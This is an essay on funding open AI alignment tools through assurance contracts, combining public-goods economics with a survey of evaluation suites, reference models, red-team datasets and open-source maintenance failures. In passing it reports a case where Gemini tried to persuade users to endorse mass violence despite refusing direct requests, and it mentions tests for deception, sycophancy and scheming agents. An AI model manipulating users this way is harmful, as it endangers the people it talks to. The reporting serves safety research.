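# Could assurance contracts fund open alignment infrastructure that no single lab will pay for?

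## Public goods, free riding and the conditional pledge

An assurance contract is a conditional pledge. An organiser offers to deliver a project, and people promise money towards it. The organiser can use the money only if total pledges reach a set threshold by a deadline. Otherwise, the organiser returns the money or never collects it. The threshold may be a sum of money or a number of pledgers. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way. Economists have discussed such contracts since at least the 1970s as a way to pay for things that many people want but nobody will buy alone.

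Open tools for AI alignment may be public goods. Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, and much of it relies on shared tools. Evaluation suites are sets of tests, with the software to run them, that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. Open reference models come with the training data and analysis tools researchers need to study their inner workings. Red-team datasets are collections of prompts and attacks for testing whether a model will misbehave. An AI company that paid for any of these and then gave it away would be paying for its competitors to use it too.

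Economists would call such tools public goods. One person's use of a public good leaves no less for others, and its owner cannot easily exclude people who don't pay. Julian Reiss gives the example of a streetlight in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Public Goods*. Bob, who has paid for the streetlight, cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting, and her benefit takes nothing from his. Similarly, anyone can download an evaluation suite that its makers have posted online, and a download uses nothing up. The makers could charge for a licence instead, but then researchers who could not pay would be unable to run the tests or check anyone else's results. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that markets may supply too little safety work in general, because a company bears the whole cost of its own measures but captures only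 part of the benefit.

Reiss gives the example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to Bob and 100 to Sally. It is worth building because its total value of 200 exceeds its cost, and if they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. Neither will buy it alone, since a lone buyer would lose 50. Each would do best if the other paid, because listening for nothing would leave them 100 ahead. So each waits for the other, and the station never goes on air. This is free riding, which means not paying for a good because others will provide it anyway.

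The economist Paul Samuelson, whose 1954 paper gave the theory of public goods its modern form, concluded that markets could not solve the problem. Alexander Tabarrok, the economist who has done most to dispute that conclusion, restated Samuelson's argument in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*, a post on the blog where he writes. Ask people what a public good is worth to them, and if their answers determine their bills, it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Everyone understates, and no decentralised system of prices can then find the right amount to produce. On this view public goods are a job for governments, which can tax. (Governments cannot observe what people want either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, so taxation settles who pays without settling how much to build.)

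Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, distinguished finding out how much of a good people want from getting them to contribute to a good whose sensible size is already clear. He addressed only the second problem. His argument therefore covers goods that come in lumps, such as a bridge or a lighthouse, and is a narrower challenge to Samuelson than it may first appear. It applies fairly well to a reference model with a stated specification and budget, but not to an open-ended programme of safety research.

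### Two reasons not to build a dike

In Tabarrok's example, a rising river threatens a plain. A dike 6 feet high will certainly hold the water back, a lower one is useless, and each resident either helps to build or stays home. The table uses Tabarrok's numbers to show one resident's payoff under three rules for starting work.

| Rule for starting work | Resident's choice | Payoff if the others stay home | Payoff if the others help |
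|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| No contract | Help | −100 | 900 |
| Only if enough people turn up | Stay home | 0 | 950 |
| Only if enough people turn up | Help | 0 | 900 |
| Only if everyone agrees | Stay home | 0 | 0 |
| Only if everyone agrees | Help | 0 | 900 |

With no contract, staying home gives a resident a higher payoff in both columns, and if everybody reasons that way the plain floods. But her motive differs between the columns. When the others stay home, she has no one to free ride on, and she stays home because she would lose 100 on a dike that will not hold. This is the assurance problem, in which people do not pay for a good because too few others may pay and their money would be wasted. When the others help, she stays home because the dike will be built anyway and she saves 50. Her absence reduces their payoff from 900 to 800, but she does not take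 that loss into account.

Tabarrok, who credits the distinction to Amartya Sen and the philosopher David Schmidtz, separates the two motives with a thought experiment. Every resident objects to free riding and would never knowingly do it, but none of them knows this about the others. Anyone who expects the rest to stay home will stay home too, because even a scrupulous neighbour does not want to shovel earth for a project that will fail. The plain therefore floods even though no one is free riding.

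An assurance contract deals with the fear of waste. The mayor asks everyone willing to help to come to the town hall, and announces that work will begin only if enough of them appear. Nobody can now lose 100, so the −100 in the table becomes 0. The right-hand column is unchanged. Staying home is still worth 950, against 900 for helping, so a selfish resident who expects the others to build will let them. Tabarrok allows that conscience, or fear of the neighbours' disapproval, might make up the difference of 50. Laboratory games in which purely selfish players would give nothing offer some support for this. Reiss reports that total contributions typically reach 40% to 60% of what would be best for the group, though they fall as the game is repeated. This is weak evidence about companies, because the players in a typical game are university students with a few euros each.

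The mayor then tries a stricter rule, under which the dike will be built only if everyone in town agrees to help. A single refusal now stops the project, so nobody can free ride. If all the others pledge, each resident is pivotal, meaning that her own pledge decides whether the contract reaches its threshold. She gets 900 by pledging and nothing by refusing. "All contribute" is now an equilibrium, a set of choices, one for each person, such that nobody would gain by changing her own while the others keep theirs.

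A game can have more than one equilibrium. Dybvig (2023), in *Multiple Equilibria*, his Nobel lecture in economics, takes two people who are to meet in New York, before mobile phones, and have not agreed where. Both going to Grand Central is an equilibrium, and both going to the Empire State Building is another. The mayor has the same trouble. If no one else is pledging, one more pledge changes nothing, so "none contribute" is an equilibrium too, as is every pattern in which two or more people hold out. Tabarrok counts over 33 million equilibria in a town of 25, with the dike going up in exactly one. (His count includes the 25 patterns with a single holdout, who would in fact gain by joining. Striking them out hardly dents the total.)

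These bad equilibria may look fragile, since under the unanimity rule a pledge never leaves a resident worse off. Tabarrok responds by assuming that pledging takes a little effort, such as a walk to the town hall. Only two equilibria then remain: everyone pledges or no one does. The second is stable because a resident who expects even one neighbour not to pledge has no reason to make the walk, and by staying home she confirms the same expectation in others. For a company, the effort would be a legal review and a budget meeting.

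Unanimity also lets any resident block the dike, even by forgetting to turn up. Real contracts usually set a lower threshold, and the table is too simple for that case because it treats the others as a block that either builds the dike or does not. The others may instead fall exactly one worker short, so that one more resident joining would get the dike built. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, studied a good that needs a certain number of fixed contributions. They found an equilibrium in which exactly the efficient number of people contribute and the rest ride free. So a threshold contract can work among selfish people, but some of them will ride free while others have to contribute.

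Tabarrok proposed paying people who pledge an extra sum, called a refund bonus, if the contract misses its threshold. Either the organiser or an outside sponsor puts up the money. A resident who expects the mayor's scheme to collapse now has a reason to pledge anyway, and if enough residents reason the same way, it succeeds. If the bonus makes pledging each person's best choice whatever the others do, the contract is called a dominant assurance contract. In the simplest version of Tabarrok's model, such a contract always succeeds, so nobody collects the bonus. He likens it to deposit insurance, where the promise to repay depositors prevents the bank run that would have made repayment necessary.

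### How the idea developed

The idea of compensating people if too few others join predates Tabarrok's contract. Dybvig and Spatt (1983), in *Adoption externalities as public goods*, analysed choices whose value depends on how many other people make them. In his lecture, Dybvig uses the example of a telephone, which is worth the price if your friends have one and worthless if nobody does, so nobody buying is one equilibrium and widespread buying is another. Dybvig and Spatt proposed that the government guarantee a minimum number of adopters and compensate those who had joined if the number fell short. With the guarantee in place, people join and the government pays nothing. Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, pointed out that this relies on the government knowing how preferences are distributed, and hence how many adopters to expect. If each person's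 preference is private and random, the number who join will vary, and a guarantor must be prepared to pay out sometimes.

Palfrey and Rosenthal studied refunds without any such guarantee. They found that adding refunds keeps every existing equilibrium and can create more, so refunds alone do not rule out failure. But when people contribute with some probability rather than for certain, refunds raise the expected number of contributors.

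Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, reached a more hopeful result. In their model, each resident may pledge any sum towards a streetlight, and a collector buys it if the pledges cover the cost and refunds everyone if they do not. The paper rules out equilibria that would not hold if people occasionally made mistakes. Every remaining equilibrium is efficient, so the streetlight is built whenever the residents together value it at more than it costs. The equilibrium in which nobody contributes is ruled out because failed pledges are refunded, so a resident who sees even a tiny chance that the others will nearly cover the cost does better to pledge.

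If pledging involves even a little trouble or expense, such as Tabarrok's walk to the town hall, a tiny chance is no longer worth pledging for, and "none contribute" passes the filter after all. The optimistic result therefore depends on pledging being free and effortless, or close to it. Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which they call "a very strong assumption". They expect a small departure from it to do little harm in the single-streetlight case. A large one could leave the light unfunded, as people contribute less and hope others will make up the difference.

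Tabarrok worked out the dominant assurance contract in 1998, before Kickstarter existed. In Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding* (2021), he described it as Kickstarter with refund bonuses and pointed to the weakness he had found in the mayor's scheme, that a good project may fail because each backer doubts the others. Conditional refunds had by then become common in commerce. *Gaining Assurances* (Lee, 2012) traced them from federal deposit insurance to Groupon and LivingSocial, websites that sold discounts only if enough customers signed up. Tabarrok has since tested refund bonuses in the laboratory with the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas, and his August 2026 post presents that work as a challenge to Samuelson.

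In these models, a dike or a streetlight needs no more spending once it is built, but software needs upkeep, the recurring cost of maintaining, securing and updating it. The question is therefore whether a conditional pledge, with or without a refund bonus, could get AI companies, foundations, governments and individual researchers to build open alignment tools that none of them will pay for alone, and to keep those tools working.

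The answer depends partly on who pays for such tools now and how large the shortfall is. Open-source software is the closest precedent for the upkeep problem, since much of it has depended on patronage, meaning gifts, grants or staff time that the giver may stop at will. Game theory can establish when pledging is in a funder's interest, but the assumptions differ a good deal between a few companies that each know what a tool is worth to all of them and a crowd whose members know only their own valuations. Laboratory experiments and crowdfunding records can show whether real people pledge as the theory predicts. Neither involves a corporate board, so the pledges that institutions have made on condition that others join them matter particularly, as does a calculation of how much each pledger would have to contribute under a contract for a specific tool.

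## The infrastructure in question and who pays for it now

At least one lab has paid to build an open alignment tool. In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, a set of alignment tests developed in its own fellowship programme. Anyone, including competitors, can use it for free to test any large language model. The premise that no single lab will pay for such tools is therefore false if taken literally, and it needs checking for each tool, with building and maintenance considered separately.

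### Evaluation suites

Petri uses AI models to test other models. As Anthropic describes it, an "auditor" model simulates a scenario, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for faults such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic has run Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably explains why it paid for the tool. A lab that has to test its own models may find a tool worth its whole cost, unlike Bob or Sally with the radio station. Publishing the tool afterwards adds little to that cost.

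Anthropic paid to build Petri, then transferred its development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation nonprofit, in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said other people would find the results more credible if Petri were independent of any lab. *Automated alignment evaluations have a place when used* quotes a description of Petri as a collaboration between Meridian Labs and a team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside the British government.

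AISI built its own suite, Inspect, and released it in May 2024. The software is used to write tests, run them on models and score the answers. More than 240 people have contributed code, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, because building the same features itself would have taken months. METR, another evaluator, built its testing platform on top of Inspect. The fact that no lab paid for Inspect is weak evidence that none would have, because the British government needed the tool for its own work, much as Anthropic needed Petri, and built it first.

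The difficulty shows up in Inspect Evals, Inspect's companion library of ready-made tests. AISI launched it in November 2024 with the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and Arcadia Impact, a British nonprofit. The library held more than 70 tests when its maintainers described their work in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), and it now holds more than 200. Each test needs upkeep. Most began as research code that wasn't written for high-stakes testing, and they rely on other people's software, which changes. When a Hugging Face library moved to version 4.0.0, some tests stopped working. Worse, others can keep running but start giving different scores without anyone noticing.

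Arcadia Impact gave figures for this upkeep in autumn 2025, in an appeal on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. AISI was paying it £53,000 for September to November. Arcadia had asked for funding to go from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but got enough for 1.2 because AISI's budget was tight and the fee now had to include value-added tax. The team needed at least 68 hours of engineers' time (apparently per week) to answer most bug reports and code submissions within about three days, and it expected to have fewer than 45. Another $50,000 would bring the quarter's budget to £90,000 and pay for the equivalent of 3.0 full-time staff.

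At that rate, proper upkeep costs about £360,000 a year, of which about £150,000 was unfunded. The library's users included AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, METR and the research organisation RAND. Some did not trust the library's versions of the tests and ran their own quality checks, duplicating one another's work. Together, they may well have spent more on these checks than repairing the library would have cost.

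A few people with grant budgets covered the shortfall. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gave $10,000 and wrote that a large funder ought to give hundreds of thousands or millions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, gave the last $20,000 and agreed that a larger funder should take over. Donors had little reason to fear waste, because paying for half the missing hours would have bought roughly half the missing work, whatever anyone else did. That makes it hard to see an assurance problem here, though users could still wait for somebody else to pay.

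By November 2026 a London nonprofit had taken over the library. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) accepts code only from contributors the maintainers have approved, and invites everyone else to host their own tests and list them in a register. Reviewing outsiders' code was a growing part of the workload in 2025, so these rules look like a way to limit maintenance work, although they could also be a response to a rise in poor submissions.

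MLCommons, an industry association that measures AI performance, found a different way to pay for AILuminate, by having companies contribute staff. AILuminate is a family of tests that send a model prompts in 12 categories of hazard. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) lists co-authors from Nvidia, Meta, Google DeepMind and Qualcomm alongside academics, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the organisations whose people have joined the working group. Direct competitors can evidently share the work of building a test suite. MLCommons still asks for more money, though, and has begun to restrict access to part of what it provides. In February 2026 it announced a programme, backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm, in which developers will run private benchmarks as a service (MLCommons, 2026). Keeping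 the benchmarks private stops free riding, but it also prevents outside researchers from inspecting them.

### Reference models

Labs often give away a model's finished weights, the numbers that define it after training. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, also need other materials from a reference model, such as checkpoints (copies saved during training), but labs rarely release these. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. By contrast, a Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

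Free riding only partly explains why labs don't release their training data. A lab that releases a model's weights has already paid for the training run, so releasing the data too would cost little. But the lab might lose considerable advantage over competitors or face lawsuits from copyright holders. A contract that splits expenses wouldn't reduce either risk, which is a reason to pay a nonprofit or a university to train the reference model from scratch.

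EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released Pythia in 2023, a suite of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each with 154 checkpoints. Stability AI, a company best known for image generation, supplied the computing. EleutherAI put the total at about 544,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, including the training of an earlier version that it later redid. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.1 million.

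Pythia needs almost none of the maintenance that Inspect Evals needs, because its files still work. But it becomes outdated as the models people care about change. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, gave this as its reason for releasing Olmicro on 30 November 2026, more than three years after Pythia. Olmicro is a suite of five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, with checkpoints, code and training logs. Keeping a reference model current means building a new one every few years, which requires a team that is still in place.

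Ai2 also makes Olmo, a line of larger open models. It estimated that the computing for Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter model released in 2025, cost about $2.75 million, but running the institute costs far more. Its five-year programme for scientific AI, with money from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, costs $152 million, or about $30 million a year.

In March 2026, Ali Farhadi stepped down as chief executive of Ai2, which has roughly 200 people, and the board appointed an interim successor, GeekWire reported. Microsoft then hired Farhadi, two senior researchers and Ai2's former chief operating officer, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. Particle News' *Microsoft hires Ai2's Ali Farhadi and UW researchers for Suleyman's superintelligence team*, a summary of GeekWire's reporting, adds that a major backer, the Fund for Science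 and Technology, was moving to a proposal-based process that favours applied projects. The interim chief executive said work on Olmo would continue, and the November release suggests that at least the research on open models has continued.

Nvidia's funding for open models now looks less certain. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, expects it to "very likely dry up" after the resignation of the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Lambert used to work on Olmo and knows the field well, but this is a forecast, and a signed five-year programme may outlast discretionary spending. He also quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who thinks the problem is a shortage of people rather than money, because most of those able to train a leading open model already work for the big labs. Patel was talking about frontier models, and a suite of small research models does not have to compete with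 those. But Ai2's departures show that a wealthy employer can hire away a nonprofit's leaders too. An assurance contract could therefore raise enough money for a training run and still not keep the team together.

Researchers also need tools for looking inside models. Google DeepMind alone built Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders released in 2024. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that break a model's internal activity into pieces people can often interpret. Training the collection took about 15% as much computing as training the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. A second version followed in December 2025. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a service run from Northeastern University, lets researchers experiment on the internals of large open models without owning the hardware. The National Science Foundation awarded $9 million for it. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing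 what sparse autoencoders find, has relied largely on philanthropic grants. Anyone who has downloaded Gemma Scope can keep using it even if Google stops supporting it, but the Fabric and Neuronpedia run on servers that someone has to keep paying for.

### Red-team datasets

Labs have published some red-team data at their own expense. In 2022 Anthropic released nearly 39,000 attacks that paid testers tried on its models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that depends mostly on philanthropy, published HarmBench in 2024, with 510 harmful behaviours that a model should refuse. Ai2 and its collaborators released WildJailbreak, with about 262,000 examples. AILuminate's collection contains 59,624 prompts and 477 images. These datasets are hard to price because much of their cost is staff time.

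The labs keep many of their newer attacks private, for good reasons. A list of working attacks helps attackers. Developers can also train their models on published prompts, after which a good score is weak evidence of how a model will handle new ones. A red-team dataset is therefore not a pure public good, because its value as a test falls as more developers train on it. Maintaining it requires writing new attacks, and its maker has to choose between sharing it openly and keeping it useful for longer.

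In a 2026 case, the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused the same request made directly. Google then built its own manipulation evaluations and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) by Founders Pledge, a charity that makes grants from entrepreneurs' donations. Google was willing to pay once FAR.AI had shown it the fault, but a test that Google builds for itself does not help other labs. Founders Pledge also observed that no other major lab was tracking persuasion as a formal capability in its published safety framework.

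### Labs, governments and philanthropists

When a lab funds outside safety work, it often gives something it sells. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service, to people doing safety research on open-weight models. The credits presumably cost Thinking Machines less than their face value, and they bring researchers to its product. They may well produce a useful dataset, but they won't pay an engineer to maintain someone else's evaluation suite.

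Governments have funded a larger share of the infrastructure than the premise suggests. Britain paid for Inspect and most of the early upkeep of Inspect Evals, and the United States paid for the Deep Inference Fabric and part of Ai2's work. Samuelson would have recommended this, but governments can lose interest. Founders Pledge judged in 2026 that political support for AISI had weakened, and spent $100,000 on a think tank's campaign to defend Britain's safety institutions.

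Philanthropists have mostly funded organisations and let them decide what to build. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety research group, in November 2025. FAR.AI announced another large round in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Grants for shared infrastructure are much smaller. Founders Pledge gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, which had already written a common format for reporting test results. Without a common format, two groups can run the same test on the same model and get different scores because nobody recorded the conditions. CAISI has adopted the format, so the grant looks like very good value. The gap between $63,000 and $36 million suggests that a shortage of money alone does not explain what goes unfunded. Looking for small,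 dull projects may simply take large funders too much effort.

### Three pooled funds

AI companies already put money or software into common pots, and three of these come closest to what an assurance contract would organise.

| Fund | Size | Backers | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (October 2023) | Over $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn | Independent safety and security research, including evaluations |
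| Alignment Project (July 2025) | Over £27 million | British, Canadian and Australian public bodies; OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services; philanthropic and venture funders | Alignment research, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million |
| Agentic AI Foundation (December 2025) | 10 software projects | Member companies, under the Linux Foundation | Upkeep of shared tools for AI agents |

The AI Safety Fund is the nearest thing to a club of labs. Its backers provided the money, and the Meridian Institute (no relation to Meridian Labs), an outside body, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry association, then took over, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 of over 100 applicants. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists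 projects that include benchmarks for cyberattacks on industrial control systems, automated red-teaming for biological risks, and monitors for scheming AI agents. The average grant was about $450,000, which gives a rough price for a new evaluation or red-team project. No project title mentions maintaining an existing tool, and the Forum has reserved the remaining money for narrow research projects. The fund is also small relative to its contributors' wealth, since Anthropic alone reached a stock-market value of $1.5 trillion in November 2026, about 150,000 times the fund's stated size.

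UK AISI runs the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million. Its first round drew more than 800 applications, of which AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund grew to £27 million as more backers joined, and OpenAI's £5.6 million made up nearly half of the increase. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not influence which projects AISI chooses, and that no single organisation can ensure that advanced AI is safe.

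The Alignment Project is good evidence that rival labs will contribute openly to the same cause, but weak evidence that they will fund lumpy goods, which may be useless unless fully funded. OpenAI's money paid for more projects from a list that AISI had already vetted. Each additional pound bought additional research, so OpenAI had no need to worry that its contribution would be useless unless others matched it. By contrast, half the price of a training run for a reference model may buy nothing that anyone can use. The Alignment Project's subject matter is also some way from infrastructure, with grants for learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

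It hasn't turned into steady funding either. UK AISI first said that applications for another round would open in the summer. In a later notice on *The Alignment Project*, it said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to make other academic grants. The first round's £27 million would have paid for a full Inspect Evals staff, at £360,000 a year, for 75 years.

The Agentic AI Foundation does attend to upkeep. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts jointly maintained open-source software, set it up with three projects, and corporate members pay dues. By October 2026 it had ten projects, including the latest four from OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Alibaba (Deutscher, 2026, *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*). OpenAI donated Open Responses, a standard way for software to communicate with AI models, based on OpenAI's own interface. If competitors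 adopt the standard, programs written for their models will also run on OpenAI's, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to want it widely used and well maintained. Anthropic probably has a similar reason to support its contribution, Agent Skills, a common format for instructions to AI agents. The foundation therefore shows that labs can share the maintenance of common software when that software helps them sell their products. A lab has no such sales incentive to maintain a test that might make its next model look bad, although it does gain something if customers and governments trust the results.

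### The money that may be coming

These sums could soon look small. In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that new giving would be around $40 billion a year. The figure comes from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of philanthropic assets. Spending a tenth of that each year gives $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The projection depends on both listings going ahead, on share prices holding, and on donors spending much faster than most foundations do.

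Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), and the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, so little of this money has reached anyone yet. Global health and animal welfare charities will also compete for it.

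If the forecast is nonetheless right and one dollar in a thousand goes to open alignment tools, that would be $40 million a year, enough to staff Inspect Evals fully and fund something on the scale of Ai2's $30 million programme. A single rich donor could then fund most of what an assurance contract might, without the contract. Berger already regards safety infrastructure as a public good that philanthropy should finance while governments prepare to regulate. Yet Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches donors with scientific projects, told AsiaOne that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard", and the history of Inspect Evals supports his view. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will soon be able to afford to cover that library's £150,000 shortfall, but each can reasonably assume that a colleague, or Coefficient Giving, is already dealing with it.

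### Building or upkeep

Labs fund a tool alone when they need it for their own models and lose little by publishing it. Petri, Gemma Scope and some red-team data fit this description, and something like Inspect probably would have too if AISI had not built it. Labs have mostly not released fully documented reference models, and they keep new attacks to themselves. Where these two goods are publicly available, nonprofits, universities and governments have supplied them.

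For evaluation software, the funding gap is in maintenance. Inspect Evals already had founders, users and more than 90 tests when it ran short of money, and any of the large labs could easily have covered the shortfall. Free riding, and perhaps inattention, fits that case better than fear of wasting money. An ordinary assurance contract is weakest in such cases because its refund protects donors from a loss they did not much fear. Its threshold would have to be high enough that a user who did not contribute would put maintenance at risk.

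Reference models suit an assurance contract better. Each generation needs a lump sum, perhaps a few million dollars including staff for a modest suite, and a partly funded training run is of little use. The cost recurs every few years. Ai2 has just paid it again, after a year in which it lost its chief executive and its funding became less secure, and nobody has committed to paying for the next generation.

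## Open-source software that depended on patrons

Long before Inspect Evals existed, companies relied on free software that others maintained. Many of the programs that keep the internet running have depended on patrons, and some failed badly. Whether an assurance contract would have helped depends on why the users had not paid, which varies from case to case.

### OpenSSL

Many websites use OpenSSL, a software library, to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 security researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let outsiders read pieces of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. Eleven developers were working on OpenSSL at the time, mostly unpaid. The foundation that handled the project's contracts employed one developer full-time and had received $2,000 in donations the year before, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?*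 A writer in ACM Queue estimated that $2,000 would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

The foundation also earned money, though never more than $1 million a year, mostly from companies that wanted a particular feature. Steve Marquess, the foundation's president, said that none of this money went towards reviewing or auditing the code, according to a news report archived by BreachExchange, a security mailing list. This looks like free riding, because companies paid for the features they wanted and left the checking they all needed to someone else.

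More money would not have fixed this quickly. In an essay linked from Zeus News, Marquess wrote that the foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts, at $250 an hour, but no qualified person was free to do the work. The work came to only 400 hours, or ten weeks for one person. A new patron in early 2014 would have had to wait for the project to find and train somebody.

Heartbleed brought in $9,000 of small donations, which Marquess did not expect to last, according to InternetNews' *More $ Less Heartbleed?*. The Linux Foundation organized a larger response, a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Its director, Jim Zemlin, telephoned technology companies and asked each for $100,000 a year for at least three years, according to MPR News' *Tech giants pony up cash to help prevent another heartbleed* (2014). Thirteen agreed within weeks, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft,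 for a total of $3.9 million, according to an Ars Technica report linked from MacSurfer. Five more had joined by the end of May, when the Linux Foundation (2014) named the first projects to receive support. eWeek (2015) put the total at roughly $5.5 million.

The initiative had some features of an assurance contract. Each company was asked for an equal share, could see who else was paying, and got a seat on the steering committee. But reports of the launch mention no threshold or refund. Zemlin told eWeek that every company he called "just wanted to help". Rivals were evidently willing to pay without any condition once a disaster had made the need obvious and someone had asked them. Part of what OpenSSL lacked before 2014 may have been someone to organise the funding.

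The initiative paid two people to work full-time on OpenSSL for three years and funded a security audit. It also supported other projects maintained by one or two people. It gave $60,000 to Werner Koch, who maintained the encryption program GNU Privacy Guard, and a month later Koch raised more than $100,000 from other donors in a week, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*. In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the initiative with the new Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

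OpenSSL (2023) described what happened after the three years ended. The project still had sponsors, but their donations varied too much from year to year for it to hire anyone. Since 2020 it has relied mainly on selling support contracts, which companies buy to get technical help, fixes for old versions, or a certificate that their products meet a US government cryptography standard. In August 2023, just over 70 contracts paid for eight full-time consultants, four times as many people as the initiative had funded. OpenSSL became stable by selling services it could withhold from those who did not pay, while keeping the library free.

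### Log4j and xz-utils

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit, maintain Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 researchers disclosed that an attacker could take over a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. *Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) notes that the software at risk ranged from Twitter to Minecraft. Repairs took up around 10% of companies' security effort for a year, according to OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026).

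A few reviewers' salaries would have cost far less than that bill, but the reviewers might not have caught the flaw. The feature that caused it had been in the code since 2013. Any company using Log4j could have read that code, and many of them employed security staff.

The link between an overstretched maintainer and a security failure is much more direct for xz-utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone and without pay, and in 2022 he told its mailing list that mental health problems had limited how much he could do. Other accounts on the list complained about the slow pace and pressed him to share control. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, who had been sending in useful changes, became a co-maintainer. In early 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a back door that could have given its owner access to a great many servers.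 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it that March while investigating why his logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

Collin needed help, and the only person who offered much of it was an attacker. A donation would have reduced the danger if it had paid for the time of someone Collin or a foundation could vet, but one given as a thank-you might have changed nothing. So an organiser who raises money for upkeep also has to find trustworthy people to do the work, as Marquess had struggled to do.

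### Ingress NGINX

Ingress NGINX failed more recently, with no single dramatic cause. It was an add-on for Kubernetes, the open-source software that companies use to run applications across many machines, and it directed incoming network traffic to the right application. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX* (2026) cites research by the monitoring company Datadog showing that about half of Kubernetes systems relied on it. For years, one or two people had maintained it in the evenings and at weekends.

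In 2024 the maintainers of Ingress NGINX announced that they would wind the project down and write a replacement, InGate. Kubernetes' *Ingress NGINX Retirement* (2025) reports that hardly anyone came forward to help with either. In March 2025 researchers disclosed a flaw, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, that could let an outsider take over a company's cluster of machines, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes project issues warning on Ingress NGINX retirement* (2026). The Heartbleed flaw had brought in millions of dollars, but this one did not bring enough help to save the project. In November 2025 Kubernetes gave users until March 2026 to move to something else.

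None of the alternatives was a drop-in replacement, so every user had to plan and pay for its own migration. CNCF's *Ingress NGINX retirement experience from end users* (2026) includes an account from a large technology company that had been working to remove its dependency, and suggests that others keep staff free for such events. Three full-time engineers would probably have cost less than $1 million a year. Together, the migrations must have cost users many times that.

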